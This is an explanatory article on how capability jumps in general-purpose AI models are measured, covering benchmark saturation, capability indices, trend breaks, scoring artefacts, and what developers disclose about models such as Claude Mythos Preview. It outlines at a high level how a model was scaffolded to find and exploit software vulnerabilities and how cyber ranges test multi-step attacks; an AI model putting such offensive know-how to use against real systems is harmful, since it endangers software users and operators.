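# Capability jumps in general-purpose AI models and the disclosure of dual-use abilities

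## General-purpose models, dual-use abilities and what there is to disclose

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can apply them to many kinds of task, from translating a letter to repairing software. Developers release new models every few months, and most are somewhat better than the last. Occasionally, a model improves on earlier ones by clearly more than the previous trend predicts, which is called a capability jump or step change. Such gains often appear in several fields at once, so a model that reasons and programs better than its predecessors is also better at breaking into computers. The developer then has to decide who may use the model and what to publish about it. The main cases, both from 2026, are Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from its rival OpenAI.

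### From data to agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these models. The core of each model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. A language model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

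Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers can train it further on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. Until about 2025, most progress came from larger models and more pretraining. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of it has come from post-training and from using extra computing power when the model is run.

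Reasoning models use much of that extra power. They write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one example from the report, a riddle describes something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained that sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose the coffee bean.

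An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tools, prompts and control code around the model make up its scaffold, which some authors call a harness. A scaffold can be quite simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Anthropic's security researchers used to look for flaws in software. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then worked on separate files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at a possible bug, ran the program to check, and reported either no bug or a bug with a demonstration of the attack. A final copy read the report and judged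 whether the bug was real and worth attention. The instruction that started each search was essentially to find a security vulnerability.

### What a score measures

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent programming benchmark of 642 tasks in real software projects. The agent receives a written specification and a copy of the project's code, which it must change to meet the specification. Tests that the agent cannot see determine whether the change works, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Such benchmarks are hard to build well. Of the 731 tasks in the previous version, Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480, many because the tests required something missing from the instructions.

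On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. The difference is two tasks, well within the margin of error, and a later model could solve at most four more tasks than Claude Opus 5. Models score so high that the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart, a problem called saturation.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, gave saturation a stricter definition with two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling, for which the best score so far serves as a stand-in. (If the top models merely bunch together well below any ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread out on it again.) Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the noise one would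 expect on a test of n tasks:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

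By this formula SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores about 0.47, which is only moderate, because the fifth-best system still trails the first by almost four points. This result depends on the choice to divide by √n, where an ordinary standard error would divide by n, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. With the full 642 tasks in the denominator, the first and fifth systems would look clearly different. The benchmark can therefore still rank systems, but it has almost no room left to register a jump by the leader, which depends more on the room above the best score than on the spread between systems.

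Scaffolds cause a different difficulty because a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the earlier SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that changing the scaffold moved results on a related benchmark by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. A change of scaffold can also alter how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent the rankings of the same models on the same tasks were across scaffolds, and estimated a reliability of 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, with wide margins of error.

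On SWE-Bench Pro V2, however, Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold changed the cost of a run more than its accuracy for open-weight models, perhaps because scores were already close to the ceiling. Still, when a developer compares a new model tested with a new scaffold to an old model's published score, some of the apparent jump may come from the scaffold.

### Flaws, exploits and practice targets

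If every door in a block of flats had the same make of lock, a vulnerability would be a defect in that lock, such as a pin that gives way under pressure. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, controls or implementation that someone could exploit or trigger. An exploit would be the bent wire that opens the defective lock, together with the skill of using it. A zero-day would be a defect that the lock's maker doesn't yet know about, so nobody is working on a better lock. Anthropic uses "zero-day" to mean the flaw itself, while NIST uses it to mean an attack that exploits the flaw.

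Once the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, but it takes time for every user to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can use the announcement of the patch to choose which software to target. Flaws that are known but not yet widely patched are called N-days, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn them into working exploits too.

Testers need a way to measure these skills without attacking real systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, each challenge hides a "flag", usually a string of text, behind a weakness in a practice system. Whoever retrieves the flag has exploited the weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used such exercises for years, but they test skills one at a time, while a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore also reports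 results from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a whole attack can run safely.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. A model that completes the attack has therefore shown that it can break into a weakly defended network, but not that it can break into a well-defended one.

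An ability that serves both protective and harmful ends is called dual-use. For example, a locksmith hired to test a building's lock does the same work as a burglar until the lock opens, and then orders a replacement. In software, a demonstration exploit convinces maintainers that a bug is real and lets them reproduce it, but it also gives an attacker much of what an attack requires.

Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them, and that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for either. But only a month earlier, the same group had judged the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A model can be useful to defenders for a while before it is much use to attackers, but Anthropic's experience gives little reason to expect that interval to last.

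Simple prohibitions therefore have a drawback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if a model refuses everything related to security, defenders lose its help as well. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software random input until it crashes, offer a hopeful precedent. They also raised fears of helping attackers, but are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too in the long run, but concede that attackers could have the advantage at first. The precedent is only partial, because a fuzzer finds the crash but a person must work out how to exploit it, whereas Mythos Preview could do both.

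### Five things to release or withhold

Releasing a model involves several choices, because a developer can share or withhold at least five things.

| What the developer holds | What releasing it involves | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone can download, run and modify the model | No |
| Access to the model | Users send requests to a model that stays under the developer's control | Yes, for future use |
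| Test results | The developer publishes scores, experiments and known failures, usually in a system card | No |
| The method | The developer publishes the data, training procedure and techniques behind the model | No |
| The model's findings | The developer tells others what the model has discovered, such as software flaws | No, though a flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix |

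The difference between releasing a model's weights and offering only access to it matters most for misuse. A developer that offers only access can monitor for harmful requests, ban users, improve its safeguards and shut the service down. Anthropic, for example, suspended two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and then restored them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options with an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors.

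The method is usually a trade secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need such secrecy, but notes that it makes the models harder to study independently. Secrecy does not fully protect the method either, since anyone with access to a model can collect its answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. Decisions about access therefore also affect how fast others catch up.

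Findings are the least familiar item, because earlier models discovered little that anyone needed to keep secret. A list of unpatched zero-days is dangerous even to people who never use the model that produced it. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, and they withheld the details. For some, they published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can in practice recover the text from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once the text is public. The group promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to those responsible for the software.

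A developer can decide each of the five separately, as the same case shows. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards that runs to 244 pages, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It was the first such card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic kept the weights, gave access to a limited group of partners for defensive security work, and held back nearly all of the flaws. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the method in only a few general sentences, which mention a mix of public, private and machine-generated data followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". A developer can also post a model's weights online and say hardly anything about how it performs on dangerous tasks.

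Anthropic called the model's gain over its predecessor a "striking leap" in the card. How can outsiders tell whether a model has really jumped when benchmarks saturate and scaffolds change between tests? If the jump is real and includes dangerous abilities, which of the five things should the developer disclose, and to whom?

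## How a jump is measured against a trend

Measuring a jump requires placing old and new models on a common scale. No single benchmark provides one for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and their replacements are too hard for older models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Researchers therefore build the scale from many benchmarks, each covering part of it.

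### From many benchmarks to one score

Examiners face the same problem when they compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory, a statistical method they use for it, estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question from the same set of answers. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability.

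Suppose a question has difficulty 2 and discrimination 1. A model with ability 2 answers it correctly half the time, because σ(0) = 0.5. A model with ability 3 answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model with ability 1 only 27%. If the discrimination were 3, these last two rates would be 95% and 5%, so the question would separate those two models much better. But it wouldn't help distinguish a model with ability 5 from one with ability 6, since both would almost always get it right.

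Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, because developers often publish only average scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The method can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. For example, an old model might have been run only on an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model was run only on a hard benchmark and also scored 50%. A third model was run on both and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes at 1, the old model's capability is 0 and the third model's is 1. The third model's 27% puts the hard benchmark's difficulty one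 unit above that model's capability, at 2. The new model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 2, two units above the old model's. A mistake in the third model's results would shift the new model's estimate too, so the method needs plenty of overlap.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both using one easy benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with more readable numbers, such as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

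One number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which is enough to draw a trend.

### The trend before and after reasoning models

The simplest way to look for a change of pace is to fit two straight lines to the best scores over time, one on each side of a breakpoint, and divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. When Ho and colleagues did this, the best breakpoint fell in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95.

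In tests on simulated data, where the right answer was known, the method usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulations contained no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions. A slope ratio near 2 is therefore a reason to investigate, but is weak evidence of acceleration by itself.

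Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) put the question to a harder test. The study used four metrics:

- the ECI;
- the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which is roughly the length of task a model completes half the time;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

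The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line. Others allowed one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, or various kinds of steady acceleration. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can always match past data well, so they judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated. They mainly compared the curves' errors over the following six months, and they checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve forecast best.

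On the first three metrics, progress had clearly sped up. Two lines fit the data best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study could not determine an exact growth rate. It also could not isolate reasoning as the cause, because developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power at run time in the same few months.

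WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because developers have not trained their models for such a restricted setting, or because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

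Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for the models before them. A new model now has to score above the faster trend to count as a jump.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 158.2 |
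| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 161.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 163.7 |

None of these models is a jump by this standard. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, half a point above the trend line. The data end just before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The trend value for 3 September is 165.3, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra would need a score of about 171 to be clearly distinguishable from normal variation around the trend. That is 5.5 points above the line, or nearly five months of progress.

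### The bend at Mythos Preview

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic built its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

The company took the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models, kept only the models that set a new record, and calculated the slope ratio at three different breakpoints. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year:

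28.8 / 15.5 = 1.86

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year:

67.4 / 15.7 ≈ 4.3

Both ratios describe the same jump, but the second is much larger because its later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early June with the same score, the gain would have taken four months, and that line would have been about half as steep. A ratio of 4.3 is therefore a poor guide to how fast Anthropic will progress, and the company wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

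The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret, since it does not need a breakpoint. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

In April, Anthropic reached a level that it would have reached in September on its earlier trend. This five-month lead also depends on the release date, and a two-month delay would have cut it to three months. The lead is uncertain too, because Mythos Preview's score has large error bars.

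Mythos Preview was a jump, but Anthropic's regular series of models carried on more or less as before. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the same line, which is less than a month's progress and within the usual scatter. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company openly ranked it below Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7 and judged that it did not move the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either (Anthropic, 2026).

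### Ahead of which model?

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, and a different comparison can shrink or remove a jump. Epoch's public data include Claude Fable 5 but have no score for Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is the general-use version, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

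In Epoch AI's figures, Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. That gap equals about four months of progress at the current rate, though the two models' error bars overlap slightly. Fable 5 scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model from any other company, and their error bars overlap almost entirely. The trend line rose by 1.8 points in the 47 days between those two releases, so Fable 5 improved on GPT-5.5 Pro by less than an average record-setting model would have.

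Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that comparing Claude models with each other is the right approach. This comparison helps show whether Anthropic's research has sped up, because it holds the company and many of its practices constant. But whether a release puts new abilities into the world depends on how it compares with the best model already available from any company. Anthropic could catch up with OpenAI by making an enormous jump over its own earlier models and still add very little to what people can already do.

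### Too few hard tests

Estimates at the frontier are uncertain partly because so few benchmarks are hard enough. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index lay below the level of Mythos Preview. On a logistic curve with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a rise in capability from 0 to 1 lifts the benchmark score from 50% to 73%, while an equal rise from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A few faulty tasks could hide a gain that small.

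Newer, harder benchmarks have the opposite defect. Almost every model scores near zero on them at first, so there is little data from which to estimate their difficulty, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes such benchmarks look harder than they are. The first model to do well on one could then get too much credit for it. (An all-or-nothing scoring rule can also make steady progress look sudden.)

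METR's time horizons have run into the same limit. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, using human working time as the measure of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

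GPT-5's horizon, for instance, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people METR timed knew as little about them in advance as a new employee would, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 could do half of everything a professional does in two hours.

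*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few months later, The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model with a horizon above 16 hours, a range in which METR has only five tasks and considers its measurements unreliable. METR also lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models for which it has no horizon.

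The time horizons could not show whether there was a jump. The best earlier model, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At tenfold growth a year, two months of ordinary progress would have raised the record to between 17 and 18 hours. The trend alone was enough to carry the next model into the unreliable range, so a result above 16 hours fits a large jump and no jump equally well. Before METR published its result, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared combined benchmark scores with time horizons for 19 models and predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. But this forecast depends on the same benchmarks that had too few hard tasks.

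The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic named as the greatest uncertainty in the AECI. A different but equally reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. To test this, the company refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and also tried leaving out whole families of them. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Random subsets cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, though. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks mostly cover what it trains its models to do, every subset will too.

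GPT-6 Astra shows how much the selection can matter. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that also combines several benchmarks. On 3 September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Astra's launch score on the index as 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points on a revised version of the index, 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Astra's measured improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to substantial mostly because the index had changed.

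Individual benchmarks remain useful if models are not yet scoring near the maximum. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. Such a result is easy to understand, but it covers only one kind of work, and whether a gain of about seven percentage points counts as a jump depends on the usual gain between releases.

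### What caused the jump?

The cause matters because it affects what comes next. A company can make its model larger once and get a single step up, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make every later step come sooner. Anthropic has a threshold for the second possibility in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules. Roughly speaking, a model crosses it if AI compresses two years of research progress into one. A slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 is close to that figure or well past it, so Anthropic had to explain why the threshold did not apply. It gave four reasons:

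1. Interviews with the people involved indicated that the gains came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models.
3. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress would less than double.
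4. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself turned out, on a closer look, to be exaggerated.

Only the interviews bear directly on why Mythos Preview was so good. The productivity survey and the exaggerated claims are about what the model did after Anthropic had built it, and the point about timing would hold even if earlier models had done most of the research. The explanation therefore rests on the evidence that Anthropic concedes it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the research are sensitive. Anthropic did give outside reviewers more information.

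The argument about productivity also depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which is difficult to estimate. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the observed fourfold productivity gain, or about 40-fold. If the pace grows as a fixed power of output, that implies a power of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 ≈ 2, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. If the power were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace and reach the threshold.

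The evidence is better on what Mythos Preview could not do. In a survey of 18 Anthropic employees, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, though four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Its reported weaknesses included judgement, checking its own work and managing vague, week-long tasks. In an external test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning result, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. But the task gave quick and clear feedback, which much AI research does not. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

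Mowshowitz favours a simpler explanation, that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old trend line, which supports him. If a new research method had improved all of Anthropic's models, or if AI had sped up the whole company, one would expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited at least a little. This support is limited because Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, and a new method might have arrived too late for Opus 4.7 or worked only on a larger model. Anthropic's account and Mowshowitz's can also both be true, because people have to work out how to train a larger model successfully.

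A lasting acceleration should eventually show up in later models. In the 12 weeks after Fable 5 came out, no model exceeded its score on Epoch AI's public index, and by the end of August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend line. This makes it less likely that AI-assisted research had already doubled the pace across the industry, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up inside one company. The index covers only models that outsiders have been able to test, and Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before disclosing that the model existed.

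## When a sudden jump comes from the way a task is scored

An ability can improve steadily while the score that measures it stays near zero and then jumps. Researchers have debated since 2022 how many of the sudden gains in language models this explains. Most of the early evidence compares models of different sizes.

### Emergence or mirage

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing.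 GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion weights, without any major change of design.

Wei and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, that a score can hide gradual progress if an answer earns a point only when every character is right. On six of the emergent tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer.

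Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose the strongest wrong option stays at 35%. The right option can rise from 10% to 34% without changing the score, but at 36% the model gets the full point. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, multiple choice and exact match.

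To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped when answers had to match exactly, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many edits each would need to become correct. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also produced an apparent jump in image classifiers that improved smoothly on single images, by giving a point only when several images were all classified correctly.

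The rescoring is the best evidence, since it changed the metric but not the answers. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported cases of emergence were mirages, not that emergence never happens.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The central effect takes one line of arithmetic. If a task needs n steps in a row, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, then

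P(complete success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

For a task of 32 steps, like the attack in AISI's best-known cyber range, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.97 | 20.1 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

The largest improvement per step, from 0.80 to 0.90, adds only about three percentage points to the chance of finishing, while the smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.97 adds 34.

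A short test makes the change look even more abrupt. A tester who gives the 0.90 model ten attempts has a 71% chance of seeing no successes, and may well report that the model cannot do the task. The 0.97 model would succeed in about four of ten attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes from the 0.90 model falls to 3%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to work out how long a task a model can complete half the time:

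H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently and a task requires all of them, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps at a per-step success rate of 0.90, 23 at 0.97 and 69 at 0.99. When the success rate is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. METR's time horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially while the gains in per-step success rate shrink.

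### Recovery and repeated mistakes

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Agents often do better than that because they can try again. Suppose an agent notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success. At p = 0.90, a step then succeeds with probability

1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

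and the chance of completing 32 steps goes from 3% to 72%. Learning to recover from mistakes can thus raise the score more than a large improvement in first attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found signs of such learning in failed runs, where newer models adapted to their mistakes more often and were less inclined to repeat an action that had not worked. A jump that comes from better recovery is a real change in what the agent can do. But some steps allow no second try, for instance if a failed exploit crashes the target or alerts a defender.

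Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a 50% chance of making no mistakes in about 69 turns, but for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the conversation grew, and fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in it. Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models this way, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

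METR's success curves alone can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, which would make the 80% time horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's measured 80% horizons were even shorter, between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons. This could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. However, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

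Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. Suppose a model succeeds in half its runs on tasks of a certain length. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, two runs on the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, both will succeed only 25% of the time.

In four experiments on two open-weight models, Ruiqi Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. Much of this effect came from the longer input that the longer tasks required. Success rates on short tasks may therefore overestimate success on long ones, even before the agent has made any mistakes.

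### When the threshold is real

An all-or-nothing score is appropriate when the outcome is all-or-nothing too. If an attack has to reach a database to steal anything, an intruder who gets stuck one step short steals nothing. For the database's owner, the difference between a 3% and a 38% chance of a complete attack matters much more than the difference between completing 9 and 20 steps on average.

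Partial credit is better for forecasting because it changes earlier. A tester who saw the average rise from 4.0 steps to 8.7 would have reason to expect complete attacks before long, while one who recorded only complete attacks would have seen almost no change. Complete successes show what the model can already do by itself, so an evaluator needs both numbers and should report them separately.

Neither number fully measures the danger from a person who uses the model. A skilled attacker could take over where the model gets stuck, so a partial attack may be enough. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at 3.4% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. If attempts are easy to make and go unnoticed, a model can be dangerous even if its score is low.

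### Jumps that survive a smoother score

An evaluator who suspects that the metric caused a jump can rescore the same outputs on a continuous scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. Some jumps remain after these checks.

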